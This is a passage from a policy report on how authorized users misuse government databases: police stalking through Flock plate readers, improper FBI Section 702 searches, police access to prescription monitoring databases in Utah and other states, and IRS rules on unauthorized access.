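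About a third of Flock's 7,000 police customers had turned the tool on by August 13, when the company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, announced a set of changes. The year before, he had told Forbes that it was not Flock's job "to police the police". He now said he had expected local lawmakers to require the optional safeguards and that they had not done so, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) describes the changes in detail.

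- **Compulsory audit.** Every police customer must adopt Audit Assistance by the end of 2026.
- **Automatic lockout.** Flock will suspend a user whose activity meets its criteria for abnormal behavior until an administrator has reviewed it. The Washington Post reported that the company was still considering this feature, but Langley's announcement presents it as a commitment.
- **Case codes.** Every police search will need a case code by the end of the year. Officers can bypass the requirement in an emergency, and the system will flag each such search for review.
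- **Shorter retention.** The default period for keeping plate data falls from 30 days to seven. Existing customers keep their current periods unless they choose to change them, and detectives can preserve data for an active case.

The lockout is the only one of these that could interrupt an officer who is still stalking someone. If it had existed in Shively and worked as described, it might have ended the searches within days. Its weakness is that in some towns the police chief is the Flock administrator, so an alert about the chief would go to the chief. The list of romantic cases includes at least four serving police chiefs. One of them, in Creve Coeur, Illinois, resigned along with his deputy after both had allegedly tracked the chief's former wife. Langley hopes that mayors and city managers will arrange outside supervision.

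*Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that each case code must come from the department's own records system, which makes lying riskier. But an officer can still enter the number of a real case, and he will be caught only if someone checks or if he uses several numbers for one plate. Shorter data retention limits how much of the past a single search can reveal. This protects people from a curious officer who looks once, but does almost nothing to hinder one who searches every day.

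Most of this was still unfinished in early December 2026. A version of Langley's announcement dated November 11 still gives the end of the year as the deadline for the audit tool and the case codes. News reports that the audit was already compulsory in August were premature. A related requirement for a second proof of identity at login took effect at the start of August and should make it harder to borrow a colleague's account.

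Thirteen states require police to audit their use of plate readers. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) describes an order Missouri's governor issued in the autumn that requires a legitimate stated purpose, monthly audits and deletion within 30 days of records not tied to an active investigation. Wyoming legislators have considered a bill that would require deletion within three minutes unless a plate is relevant to a case or a violation. California's law on unauthorized searches does not cover plate-reader data. That is at least part of the reason the San Jose officer who allegedly passed a woman's whereabouts to his cousin, her abuser, was not charged, though the police department fired him.

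### The cases that followed

Arrests and dismissals mounted as departments turned the tool on. In July, Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after it flagged signs of misconduct. Savannah fired six employees in August, and its mayor said "the safeguards worked". That month, Bibb County arrested three former deputies accused of tracking people they had relationships with, and the sheriff credited Audit Assistance. DeKalb County suspended eight employees after an audit but did not dismiss or charge any of them.

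Some later allegations involve far more searches than those in Braselton or Shively. A deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces more than 400 felony charges for allegedly running 6,000 searches for his wife, an ex-girlfriend and others. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 counts for allegedly running over 10,000 searches on a former girlfriend and her acquaintances, and the department switched off all its Flock cameras. Cases continued into December, when DeFlock The USA's *When the Watchers Get Watched* (2026) reported charges against two officers in southern Illinois.

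Some of those caught were not stalkers. Fayetteville, Georgia, fired three officers who had allegedly looked up themselves, friends or relatives. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten searches for a co-worker who had no login, and the sheriff's office dismissed an investigator over as few as two improper searches. Audits and investigations can evidently find even a few improper searches when an agency looks closely. In Effingham County, a former sheriff's employee allegedly used the system more than 60 times in three weeks after he had moved to another employer. That was a failure to close an account and has little to do with what vetting could detect.

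### What the arrests say about the safeguards

Flock argues that the arrests show its system working. Langley accepts that some misuse is inevitable and says the company must make sure officers know they will be held accountable. He told an audience in April that the Braselton chief would have done this "one way or another", and that he would accept such cases in exchange for the million or more criminal investigations that Flock says it supports each year. David Ulevitch, a partner at the Flock investor Andreessen Horowitz, called the known cases an "infinitesimally small number" and credited the company with exposing officers who would otherwise have gone unpunished.

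The fifty officers caught are a small share of Flock's 140,000 users, about one in 2,800, but the ACLU replies that nobody knows what share of violators they represent. Flock's tools could be catching 95 percent of violators or 5 percent, and the known arrests fit either figure. In Minnesota, 0.8 percent of the users of the state's driver website were confirmed to have misused it in 2012. The same rate would mean about 1,100 Flock users a year.

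The recent arrests also count against the claim that misusers are few. Arrests have risen partly because departments started looking for misuse, and the misuse they found had often gone on for a long time. An officer in Haines City, Florida, allegedly searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026. A Louisiana deputy allegedly searched for his former fiancée for several years before a reporter's question led to his dismissal. If a third of agencies found this much in a few months with one new tool, the earlier count was too low, and the agencies that have not turned the tool on probably have cases of their own.

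Ulevitch makes a stronger case for the value of the log. Without it, prosecutors in Shively would have had only a woman's suspicion and an officer's denial. The Institute for Justice objects that log reviews, and even a supervisor's approval, at most catch some offenders after the damage is done. It wants police to get a warrant before searching. Christian Quinn, a former police commander, replied to similar proposals that officers usually need plate information quickly and that the delay could put people at risk. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Norfolk's cameras do not violate privacy rights, but warned that this could change as the technology expands. The institute said it would appeal.

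In August, the ACLU asked for an independent evaluation of the audit tool, which had never had one. An evaluator would have to draw a random sample of all searches and have someone outside the department review the case behind each one, because counting only the officers the tool flags would not show what it misses. This would be slow, and difficult for the many searches whose only stated reason is "inv".

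## FBI searches for Americans in foreign intelligence data

Between 2016 and 2021, FBI staff ran very large numbers of improper searches in a database of foreign intelligence. Most of them seem to have thought they were doing their jobs, unlike a police officer who tracks a former partner through plate readers and knows the search is forbidden. They had also passed the most extensive vetting of any group in this report. Everyone who works for the FBI needs a Top Secret clearance, which involves a long background investigation, interviews with people who know the applicant and a polygraph test.

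### How Americans get into the data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, let the government collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each target. The statute expired in June 2026, but collection continues for now. Agencies choose targets by phone number or email address, and American communications companies must hand over the messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, reviews the rules once a year. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the spy agencies.

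The government may not target Americans under this law, but if an American writes to a target, those messages end up in the data too. The FBI receives only the material on targets relevant to its full national security investigations. In 2025, these were about 3 percent of all targets, or roughly 10,600.

A search for a US person checks this stored material for a name, phone number, email address or other term that identifies a citizen, a permanent resident or an American company. It collects nothing new, but it can bring up private messages that no judge has approved reading. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched the data in the year starting in April 2024.

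A search is legal only if the searcher is looking for foreign intelligence, has specific facts that make the search term reasonably likely to find some, and designs the search to return no more than necessary. This standard is much stricter than the rule for driver records, which police may use for almost any part of their work.

### The improper searches

Around 2016, Justice Department lawyers who review the FBI's searches noticed an increase in searches that broke the rules. Staff were searching for damaging information on whole lists of people and giving one justification for each list. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's practice violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

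The violations continued. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists several from 2020 and 2021:

- a batch job on people arrested during the protests and civil unrest of summer 2020
- searches for people suspected of involvement in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021
- batch jobs on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign
- searches for members of Congress

These searches were official but too broad. An arrest at a protest gives no reason to expect the person's name to appear in the messages of foreign intelligence targets, though it may justify a police inquiry. The court attributed much of the problem to the FBI's "unreasonably lenient" reading of the standard.

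Some staff did not know they were searching the foreign intelligence data, because until mid-2021 FBI systems included it in every search unless the user opted out. The designers chose this default so that nobody would overlook a threat.

The inspector general's report describes no cases of employees searching for a spouse or neighbor. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI ruled on more than 800 matters involving improper searches. It found six employees negligent and referred one for possible intentional or reckless misconduct, over searches for journalists that lacked the required approval. This is good evidence that personal misuse was not the main problem, but weaker evidence that it was absent, because before 2024 the lawyers saw only samples, and an agent with a plausible story could have avoided detection.

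Some users evaded the controls, apparently for convenience. One of the six negligent employees labeled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a justification.

### What the FBI changed

1. In June and August 2021 the FBI reset its two main search systems to leave out Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it. This stopped most accidental searches.
2. Since 2019 users had needed to give a written justification for searching for an American, but they could pick one from a menu. The court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, so in the fall of 2021 the FBI began to require an explanation in the user's own words. Users still wrote it after running the search, and some found ways to read the results without writing anything. Since September 2023 they have had to write it first.
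3. From June 2021 an FBI lawyer had to approve any batch job of 100 or more searches, and from September 2023 any batch job at all. In March 2022 the FBI also began to require approval for sensitive searches. Those on politicians and journalists went to the deputy director, the FBI's second-highest official.
4. In November 2021 the government issued guidance with examples of proper and improper searches. Since 2022 users have had to complete an online course every year or lose access.
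5. In June 2023 the FBI introduced escalating penalties for negligence. After a first incident, the employee loses access until retrained. After a second within 24 months, a lawyer must approve all of that person's searches for between two weeks and a year. A third leads to a review that can end access for good.
6. In April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act wrote most of this into law. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, except in emergencies, and the Justice Department to audit every search labeled as one within 180 days. It banned nearly all searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The FBI has let only lawyers give the approvals, apart from those reserved for the deputy director.

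Official accounts of the fifth change conflict. According to *Section 702 By the Numbers*, the FBI immediately suspends the access of anyone involved in an incident. The inspector general found that suspension was not automatic and that officials sometimes waived it, for example after a typing error.

### Yearly counts and compliance rates

Each year's count runs from December of the previous year to November. The last column shows the share of reviewed searches that failed the three-part standard, where the inspector general gives a figure.

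| Year | Search terms for Americans | Failed the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | – |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | – |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 0.7% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | – |

Earlier official reports gave higher totals, such as around 200,000 for 2022, because they counted repeated searches for the same term. If ten agents search for the same email address, the newer method counts it once. The newer figures count search terms, not people, so one person's name, passport number and email addresses each count separately. Batch jobs also raise the totals. If a batch of 50 terms includes one American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans.

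The 2021 figure is a poor baseline because most of that year's increase came from batch jobs in a single investigation of foreign hackers who were trying to break into American infrastructure. Searches fell 86 percent from 2020 to 2022, compared with 96 percent from 2021 to 2022.

The compliance rate of 98.6 percent comes from the 1.4 percent error rate that Justice Department lawyers found in the year after the 2024 act. Their total of about 9,089 searches includes repeats, so it doesn't match the table. The lawyers work outside the FBI but in the same department, and the inspector general relied on their judgments without examining individual searches. Apart from the typing errors, 13 searches failed the legal standard because they were too broad, mostly because the user had left out a filter. Only 18, about one in 500, failed because the user had too few facts to justify the search.

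The later figure of 98.9 percent comes from reviews by the same lawyers, but the fact sheet does not give the period or the number of searches. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is therefore not evidence of further improvement.

### Which change did the work

The FBI made so many changes in so few years that the inspector general did not try to measure the effect of each, but their timing gives some clues.

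Switching the default probably reduced searches more than any other change. In April 2022 the court compared the three months after the switch with a three-month period earlier in 2021. It found a "precipitous decline" in searches for Americans and could see no explanation other than the switch. The change was easy to make and did not depend on anyone's judgment.

Good evidence also supports requiring approval for batch jobs. Batch jobs produced tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021. Since September 2023, when the FBI began to require a lawyer's approval for every batch job, reviewers have found two batch jobs that failed the legal standard. The FBI also ran far fewer batch jobs, with 13 in the year to November 2024 compared with 153 in the nine months to November 2022.

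The case for requiring approval for every search for an American is less clear. The total fell by 90 percent in the year to November 2024, but most of the fall must have come before the act introduced this rule. That year began more than four months before the act passed. Even if all 5,518 terms dated from those months, the FBI would have been searching at a pace of about 14,000 a year, a quarter of the previous year's total. The near disappearance of batch jobs is a more likely cause of the fall.

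Approval may still have improved the remaining searches. The share that failed the legal standard fell from 3.1 percent in 2022 to 0.7 percent after the act, and the Justice Department lawyers partly credited approval for the drop. Most of the remaining failures are errors an approver could not have prevented, such as an agent mistyping a phone number that a lawyer had approved.

Users searched without the required approval in 49 cases, 23 of them in the first two months. The system asks the user to type in the approver's name and the date, but the approval form is stored elsewhere, so only a later audit can show that nobody approved the search. In seven searches involving the news media, the lawyer who handled the form failed to remind the user that the deputy director also had to approve them. Prior approval worked here alongside a complete log and an audit, and would probably be less effective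 without them.

The FBI keeps no record of refusals, so nobody knows how often approvers refuse searches, or whether approval mainly stops weak searches or mainly discourages people from proposing them. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, said he had turned down several sensitive requests, and another witness remembered two or three. The inspector general recommended recording refusals, but the FBI replied that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy.

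The error rate fell about thirteenfold between 2021 and the year after the act, while the number of search terms fell more than 150-fold between 2020 and 2024. Improper searches therefore fell mostly because the FBI searched less.

### Did useful searches disappear too?

Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the department's inspector general that they were very worried about the decline, because agents who search too little may miss a threat. They blamed the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of punishment, and some had heard colleagues talk of "FISA jail". But none of the witnesses who run searches said they were reluctant to search themselves. Nobody has studied the question, and the inspector general's report contains no example of a threat that the FBI missed.

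The searches that disappeared in 2021 were largely accidental, so losing them probably did little harm. The later declines are more worrying, because by then users had to choose to search the data. Some searches also protect the person searched for. In 2025 the FBI used 786 terms mainly to protect people, for example by finding out whether foreign hackers were attacking them. ODNI argues that even an empty result can clear an innocent person who shares a suspect's name, although the many searches that return nothing make the form seem a waste of time.

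The experience of one mid-sized field office suggests that the burden of reviewing searches is manageable. Since June 2023, the office has required a lawyer's approval and a written justification for every search of the data, including searches for foreigners. Its staff told the inspector general that the lawyers were managing the workload and that agents liked having protection if someone later questioned a search.

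### Searches that nobody counted

The yearly totals depend on users labeling Americans correctly. In 2021 reviewers found more than 60,000 labeling errors, and over 90 percent were Americans labeled as foreigners. Such errors are much rarer now but still occur. In a review of 18 field offices and one headquarters division after the act, 64 of 10,667 searches labeled as foreign were for Americans. The review covered periods of 60 to 90 days, which implies at least 260 errors a year in those offices alone. But any projection is unreliable, because one employee who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 such errors found in all the reviews.

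The filter tool critics have cited left a bigger gap. A user who had opened a target's communications could pick someone from a list of people in contact with the target and read only that person's messages. Picking an American was in effect a new search, but the system did not require a justification or approval.

The Justice Department lawyers have no access to the system. They sometimes watch FBI staff use it, and they learned of the filter around August 2024. They told the court, and the FBI switched the filter off in early 2025. It came back later that year in a form that records each use as a search.

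The lawyers thought that most of the unrecorded searches would have met the legal standard, because the filter only narrowed a search the user had already made. That is reasonable, but the user may still have lacked grounds to single out a particular American. The count of 5,518 terms for 2024 leaves out any that staff searched for only through the filter. Some of the rise to 7,413 in 2025 may have occurred because the FBI started counting them.

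### The audit office and the law since April 2026

The FBI set up an Office of Internal Auditing in 2020 to check its own compliance. The office was always short of staff. During the inspector general's review, its national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told the office's staff that they would become part of its Inspection Division and lose their own assistant director, who resigned the next month. The change was still awaiting the Justice Department's approval when the inspector general reported that October. The contract for the unit's three contractors was to end in 2026.

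The office duplicated much of the Justice Department lawyers' work, so its decline matters less than it would if it were the only check. The lawyers' role is more important, but as Congress wrote it in 2024, their duty to audit every labeled search lasted only until April 20, 2026. The inspector general recommended that the lawyers continue the audits regardless, and the FBI said it would keep working with them to review all such searches.

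Section 702 was also due to expire that day. Congress extended it for ten days (Guariglia, 2026, *Keep Pushing*) and later until June 12. The House rejected a further extension on June 11, and the law lapsed the next day. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the court continues to oversee them. The restrictions on searches therefore still apply. The court last approved the program in March 2026, and the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

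*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters want to restore Section 702 through the annual defense bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably change the law, takes office. On November 18, it was still unsettled whether the bill would include it (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). More than 25 civil society groups oppose the plan and want a court order to be required before anyone searches for an American. A federal district court ruled in January 2025 that such searches ordinarily need a warrant (EFF, *Decoding 702*), but the agencies have continued them without one.

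## Prescription monitoring databases

Utah has already tried the kind of rule that civil liberties groups want for the FBI. Since May 2015, its police have needed a warrant to look up someone's prescriptions in a state database, and their use of it fell by 95 percent in the first six months. Legislators passed the requirement after a detective investigating a theft searched the records of 480 fire department employees without a suspect.

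### What the databases record

Controlled substances are drugs, such as opioid painkillers, sedatives and stimulants, that the law restricts because people may abuse them or come to depend on them. When a pharmacy dispenses one, it reports the patient's name, the prescriber, the drug, the quantity and the date to a state database called a prescription drug monitoring program. The entry contains no diagnosis, but *Your prescriptions aren't private*, a 2016 Scripps News report by Greenblatt and Hill, pointed out that a list of drugs can reveal treatment for cancer, a psychiatric disorder or gender reassignment. By then, every state except Missouri had a program.

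Prescription monitoring programs let a doctor see whether a patient is getting the same drug from several other doctors, a practice called doctor shopping. They also help investigators find doctors who prescribe far too much. States weigh these aims differently. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) originally funded most of the programs, but Oregon's health authority told InvestigateWest that its program was not a law enforcement tool.

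In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law that set up a central file of everyone who received the most tightly controlled medicines. Doctors and patients had sued because they feared the information would become public, but the Court found that this risk was not enough to make the law unconstitutional. New York gave access only to its health department and the department's investigators, however, and released records for criminal cases on a judicial subpoena or court order, according to the National Alliance for Model State Drug Laws' *Prescription Monitoring Programs, Pharmacy Records and the Right to Privacy* (2014). The Court therefore did not have to decide whether police officers may search such a file whenever they see fit.

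Later courts have disagreed about that. Kentucky's supreme court ruled in 2007 that patients had no reasonable expectation of privacy against the limited access the state allowed, partly because officers had to certify that they were investigating a particular person. Louisiana's supreme court ruled in 2009 that investigators need a warrant to search prescription records.

### Clinicians and investigators

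Prescribers and pharmacists get access because they hold a license, so their licensing board did most of the vetting. Utah Code's *Access to database* allows a doctor to look up a current or prospective patient to treat them or check for fraud, and a former patient only to check for fraud. A pharmacist may search in connection with dispensing a drug. Clinics can nominate employees to search on their behalf, and the state runs background checks on these employees and gives each one a separate password.

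Utah law also ends a doctor's access when the license ends, but The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that state auditors found the agency in charge had sometimes left physicians with expired licenses in the system. Many users could log in with a state-issued ID and a four-digit PIN.

Investigators include police, prosecutors, probation officers and medical boards. Unlike clinicians, they are often looking for evidence against the person they look up. Utah's governor was uneasy about this in 1995, when he let the law creating the database take effect without his signature. He warned that he would try to have the database disbanded if anyone used it for another purpose. The law gave access to six groups then, and to 16 by 2015.

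States have set very different conditions for police access. The table shows some of the rules in 2015 and 2016, drawn from Greenblatt and Hill and from the Office of the Utah Legislative Auditor General's *A Review of the Use of the Controlled Substance Database* (2015).

| What an officer needed | Who judged the grounds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A login and a statement that there was an investigation | The officer | West Virginia |
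| A login and a case number | The officer | Indiana |
| A written statement, notarized or declaring probable cause | The officer | Arizona, Alabama |
| A court order or subpoena, for good cause | Usually a court | Colorado |
| A warrant or court order, on probable cause | A judge | Utah, Kansas, Minnesota, Oregon |

Probable cause means substantial evidence that the records are connected to a crime, and a judge must decide independently whether that evidence exists. 31 states let police search these databases without court authorization, and at least 15 of them gave officers their own logins.

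Until 2015, officers in Arkansas needed an open investigation, a case number and a warrant to search the state's prescription database, and they obtained about 200 warrants a year. A new law that year let them take a two-day course instead, so a judge no longer had to approve each search. Their chief or sheriff also had to have passed the course.

A state's warrant rule may not bind federal agents. The DEA can issue administrative subpoenas without a judge's approval, and in 2017 federal courts let it use them to get records from Oregon and Utah over the states' objections. The judge in the Utah case wrote that patients had "no reasonable expectation of privacy" in such a heavily regulated industry, according to The Marshall Project's *Guess Who's Tracking Your Prescription Drugs* (2017).

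### The search of 480 fire department employees

In April 2013, staff at the Unified Fire Authority, which serves the communities around Salt Lake City, discovered that someone had drained morphine from vials in its ambulances and refilled them with saline. Injured people may have received saline instead of morphine. An audit found tampering at three of the authority's 26 stations.

A detective in the suburb of Cottonwood Heights obtained a list of 480 employees and looked up every one in the prescription database. His aim was to "develop suspect leads of those who have the appearance of Opioid dependencies", according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit in *Pyle v. Woods* (2017). A paramedic's defense lawyers wrote in *Motion to Suppress* (Skordas and Skordas, 2014) that he ran the search the same day he learned of the thefts and picked out four people.

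This was a poor way to find the thief. An opioid prescription shows that a doctor has treated a patient for pain, but someone who steals morphine from an ambulance may do so because no doctor will prescribe it. The search was also much wider than it had to be. If the 480 employees were spread evenly across stations, only about 55 worked at the three that were affected. The paramedic had never worked at any of those three, according to his lawyers.

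The police never solved the thefts, but prosecutors charged three employees with prescription fraud, according to the ACLU of Utah's *Utah v. Pyle* (2014). One was a recently promoted assistant fire chief who had worked there for 24 years. In May 2013 he faced 14 felony counts of obtaining a prescription under false pretenses. Prosecutors alleged that he had obtained a painkiller, a muscle relaxant and a sleeping pill from three doctors who did not know about one another, according to Romero and Cabrero in *UFA assistant chief charged with prescription fraud*.

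The assistant chief's lawyer said that he had seen the three doctors over 11 years for separate medical needs and had always followed their directions. He had injured his back in an accident and had both knees replaced. The district attorney dropped all 14 charges in the fall of 2014, about a month before trial, because the doctors' testimony was weaker than prosecutors had first thought. By then he had been on paid leave for more than 16 months. The database could show that three doctors had prescribed the drugs, but the alleged crime depended on what he had told each of them.

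The case against the paramedic also failed. The district attorney had declined to charge him, but the state charged him in November 2013, while he and his wife were adopting two boys. His lawyers asked the court to exclude the database evidence because the detective had no warrant. The court agreed, and the state dropped its appeal, according to *HB 117*, an article by the Libertas Institute, a Utah group that supports the warrant rule.

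### What the lawsuit decided

Both men sued the detective, the mayor and the city of Cottonwood Heights, and both lost. The appeals court ruled in 2017 that the detective had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier law had made it clear that their conduct was unconstitutional. When he ran the search, no court had held that state police need a warrant to search a prescription database. The judges declined to decide whether they do.

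The claims against the city failed for other reasons. The assistant chief had not shown that the detective was following a city policy, and the paramedic had not notified the state attorney general that he was challenging a state law.

The men also relied on a federal law about credit reports, which exempts investigations of suspected misconduct at work. They argued that the exemption required prior suspicion of a particular person, and that the search had been a fishing expedition. The court replied that the detective had narrowed his search to employees with access to the ambulances. That was still a broad search, covering 480 people when the tampering had happened at three stations. The mayor defended the search as lawful but later accepted that police could have made it narrower.

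The case is an awkward example of misuse because the detective had valid access, an official purpose and a real crime to investigate, and Utah law did not require a warrant. His search counts as an over-broad official search mainly by the standard Utah adopted two years later. Vetting him more thoroughly would not have prevented it, because he was doing what his employer wanted.

### What the warrant rule changed

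The new law took effect on May 12, 2015. The auditors wrote that two cases seemed to have prompted it. They did not name the cases, but one was probably the fire department search and the other a case in the city of Vernal. Authorities said a police detective there had used the database to look up a couple's prescriptions and then stolen painkillers from their home on visits that coincided with their refills. The couple said he had come at least 30 times for what he called "pill checks". They caught him with a hidden camera. He pleaded no contest to unlawful use of database information and guilty to a drug charge, and received 18 months' probation.

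Police must now be investigating a specific person in connection with a controlled substance, and they send the warrant to the state agency, which runs the search. In the year before the change, 391 officers and other officials searched the database in 2,851 cases, or 238 a month. In the six months after the change, they obtained 71 warrants, about 12 a month.

The case count understates the number of people searched for, since one case can cover several people. The bill's sponsor said police searched the database up to 11,000 times a year, according to Health Data Management's *Utah Questions Police Access to Controlled Substances Database*.

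Some of the decline had little to do with detectives. Probation offices accounted for at least 524 of the 2,851 cases and the state medical examiner for 246, together more than a quarter. The law now lets probation officers look up people they directly supervise without a warrant, and the medical examiner's office has separate access to the data.

To see what police had been using the database for, the auditors drew a random sample of 40 earlier cases from four agencies. They questioned 24 of them:

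- Ten were routine checks on people on probation or parole.
- In five, the agency was not sure why anyone had run the search.
- Four were background checks on people applying to become police officers.
- Three were investigations of deaths.
- Two belonged to the DEA, which did not share the details.

The auditors did not conclude that any of these searches broke the law, which was vague. None of the four agencies had a policy on using the database. In the other 16 cases, officers had checked whether a suspect had a valid prescription. Ten of these led to charges and three cleared the suspect.

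If those 16 cases were typical, police had been running about 95 useful searches a month before the change, eight times the number of warrants they later obtained. The sample was small, so this is a rough estimate, but the warrant rule almost certainly stopped many legitimate searches along with the questionable ones. Officers told the auditors that the process had become circular, because they now needed probable cause to run the searches they had once used to build it. Some had stopped using the database.

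The auditors offered legislators a choice between keeping the warrant requirement and letting a senior person inside the police agency approve searches on a lower standard of evidence. Legislators kept the requirement, and bills to loosen it failed in 2018 and 2020.

### Searches in states with and without a warrant rule

Greenblatt and Hill's Scripps News investigation found that police searched prescription histories at least 344,921 times in 2014 and 2015 in the states that required no court authorization. This was more than six times the total in all the states with stricter rules.

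These are raw totals for groups of 31 and 18 states. The difference per state is at least 3.5 times, though this is approximate because Alabama, Georgia, Maine and New Jersey gave no figures.

Texas required no warrant and reported 57,477 police searches. California required one and reported less than a third as many, despite having nearly 50 percent more people. But the warrant rule is not the only thing that determines how often police search. Indiana also required no warrant, and it reported 50,447 searches with about a quarter of Texas's population.

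The comparison also can't show that the warrant rules caused the difference, since states whose police rely heavily on the database may be less willing to adopt such rules. Utah provides better evidence of cause because the same police forces can be compared before and after a change. Neither comparison measures misuse, since a high number of searches may reflect many drug investigations, and even a small number may include an officer looking up his neighbors.

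### The South Carolina pharmacist

In 2015 South Carolina charged a pharmacist from the town of Hollywood and a drug tester from Charleston with conspiring to take records from the state's prescription database. Prosecutors alleged that the pharmacist used his legal access to retrieve the records of people who were not in his care and gave them to the drug tester, who passed them to attorneys for use in family court. A parent could use prescription records there to show that the other parent takes opioids, for example, but the court records did not specify how anyone had used them.

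Both men pleaded not guilty. The drug tester's lawyer said that his client had sought records only with a court order, a subpoena or the patient's consent, according to Drug Topics. Even if this was true, it would not settle whether a pharmacist was allowed to supply the records using a login meant for looking up his own patients.

The pharmacist faced up to ten years in prison on each of two counts of improperly accessing and sharing records, and both men faced up to five years for conspiracy. News coverage appears to stop soon after the pleas, and it is unclear how the case ended.

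These were the first charges under the state's prescription monitoring law since it took effect in 2006, according to a newspaper report cited by the privacy blogger Dissent (2015) in *SC*. By the time of the charges, the database held more than 63 million records. One prosecution in nine years could mean that misuse was rare or that hardly anyone was looking for it.

The pharmacist's history also bears on vetting. In 2005 he was charged with stealing painkillers from his pharmacy for his own use, and the court dismissed the charge after he completed a year of probation. He still had access to the database ten years later. A licensing body could reasonably give someone a second chance, and an old theft charge is weak evidence that a person will later share records.

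### How misuse comes to light

Most programs had done little to look for misuse when Greenblatt and Hill surveyed them. Of the 49 that responded, 34 had never done an audit, including 23 of the 31 that gave police access without a warrant. New Mexico was one of the 23, and its head of licensing said he trusted police agencies to supervise their own officers. The Albuquerque police told the reporters that they had never requested access to the database, but state records showed that at least two people from the department had been using it, one of whom made 35 requests in 2015.

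Anyone in Utah's database can ask for a list of the people and organizations that have received information about them, unless an investigation is under way. Unlike the license plate websites, the list does not depend on a police department releasing its log. But patients have to think of asking, and many will not know that the database exists. The fire department employees whom the detective did not pursue would have had no reason to ask.

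Oregon puts more of the burden on the state. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Unauthorized Access/Improper Disclosure*, program staff monitor the system for unusual use, and the authority must investigate every written complaint from a patient. If it finds an improper disclosure, it must notify the state attorney general and each person affected. The attorney general can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, and a victim can sue for $1,000 or actual losses, whichever is greater. The duty to notify is especially valuable for people who did not suspect a disclosure.

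The complaint process is less helpful to them because a patient has to state who they think looked, at what information, when, and why the access was improper. Someone in a custody dispute might know these details, but someone whose records were sold by a stranger probably would not.

Oregon also reduces the amount of misuse there is to detect. Police have no logins and need a court order to get a copy of a patient's record. The state destroys personal information after three years, so anyone who misuses the database can see only recent prescriptions.

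Improper searches by clinicians are harder to count than those by police. Doctors and other users searched state prescription monitoring programs more than 910 million times in 2020, according to American Medical Association figures in Pain News Network's *Are Rx Drug Databases 'Trojan Horses' for Law Enforcement?*. If one search in 10,000 was improper, there would have been about 91,000 improper searches. Utah's auditors reviewed only law enforcement and said they could not comment on the other groups with access.

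A pharmacist's searches should be easier to audit than a police officer's. The database records where each patient filled their prescriptions, so a reviewer could list the people a pharmacist looked up who had never bought a controlled drug at that pharmacy. Some of them would be customers whom the pharmacist had rightly turned away, and the reviewer would need the pharmacy's records to tell them from the rest. Hospitals have the same difficulty telling legitimate access from misuse when staff open the files of patients they are not treating.

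## Tax records at the IRS

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, can check the searches of all its staff against their work, much as a reviewer could check a pharmacist's searches against the pharmacy's customers. It can do this because employees may look up a taxpayer only for work that reached them through official channels, such as a case from a manager, a letter, a phone call or a visit to an IRS office. A police officer may have many good reasons to look up a stranger's car, but an IRS employee who opens the file of someone unconnected to their work has to explain why.

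### Who gets access

In July 2023, 91,661 people, including 5,068 contractors, had permission to use at least one of the 276 IRS systems that hold sensitive taxpayer data, according to *Access to and Safeguarding Federal Tax Information, Investigating Unauthorized Access* (2024). The report is from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a watchdog outside the IRS that investigates misconduct by IRS staff.

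Before hiring anyone, the IRS checks their fingerprints with the FBI, their credit, their citizenship, whether they have paid their taxes, and any earlier discipline at the agency. A new employee's full background investigation starts only after hiring, and the IRS tries to finish it within a year. A contractor generally needs a favorable result from a background investigation before using a sensitive system, though the IRS can grant interim access. Managers must periodically confirm that each user still needs access.

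These rules sometimes failed. TIGTA found 19 contractors who had access although their latest background check was unfavorable. The IRS revoked access for eight, and the other 11 later received a favorable result.

### What counts as misuse

In its staff manual, the IRS (2026) calls misuse of taxpayer records UNAX, short for unauthorized access, attempted access or inspection. The term covers only willful conduct, so mistyping a taxpayer's number does not count. Staff may not look at their own records or those of spouses, former spouses, other relatives, friends, neighbors or co-workers. If such a person's case reaches them through normal work, they must pass it to a manager. Staff also may not browse the files of celebrities and politicians.

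This rule is easier to enforce than one that depends on the searcher's purpose. The IRS gives such cases to another employee, so a search for a former spouse is improper whatever the reason. The agency also has much of the information needed to spot these searches, since tax returns list spouses, dependents and home addresses.

Congress made willful browsing a crime in 1997, after the prosecution in *United States v. Czubinski* failed. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Willful disclosure of tax information is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison.

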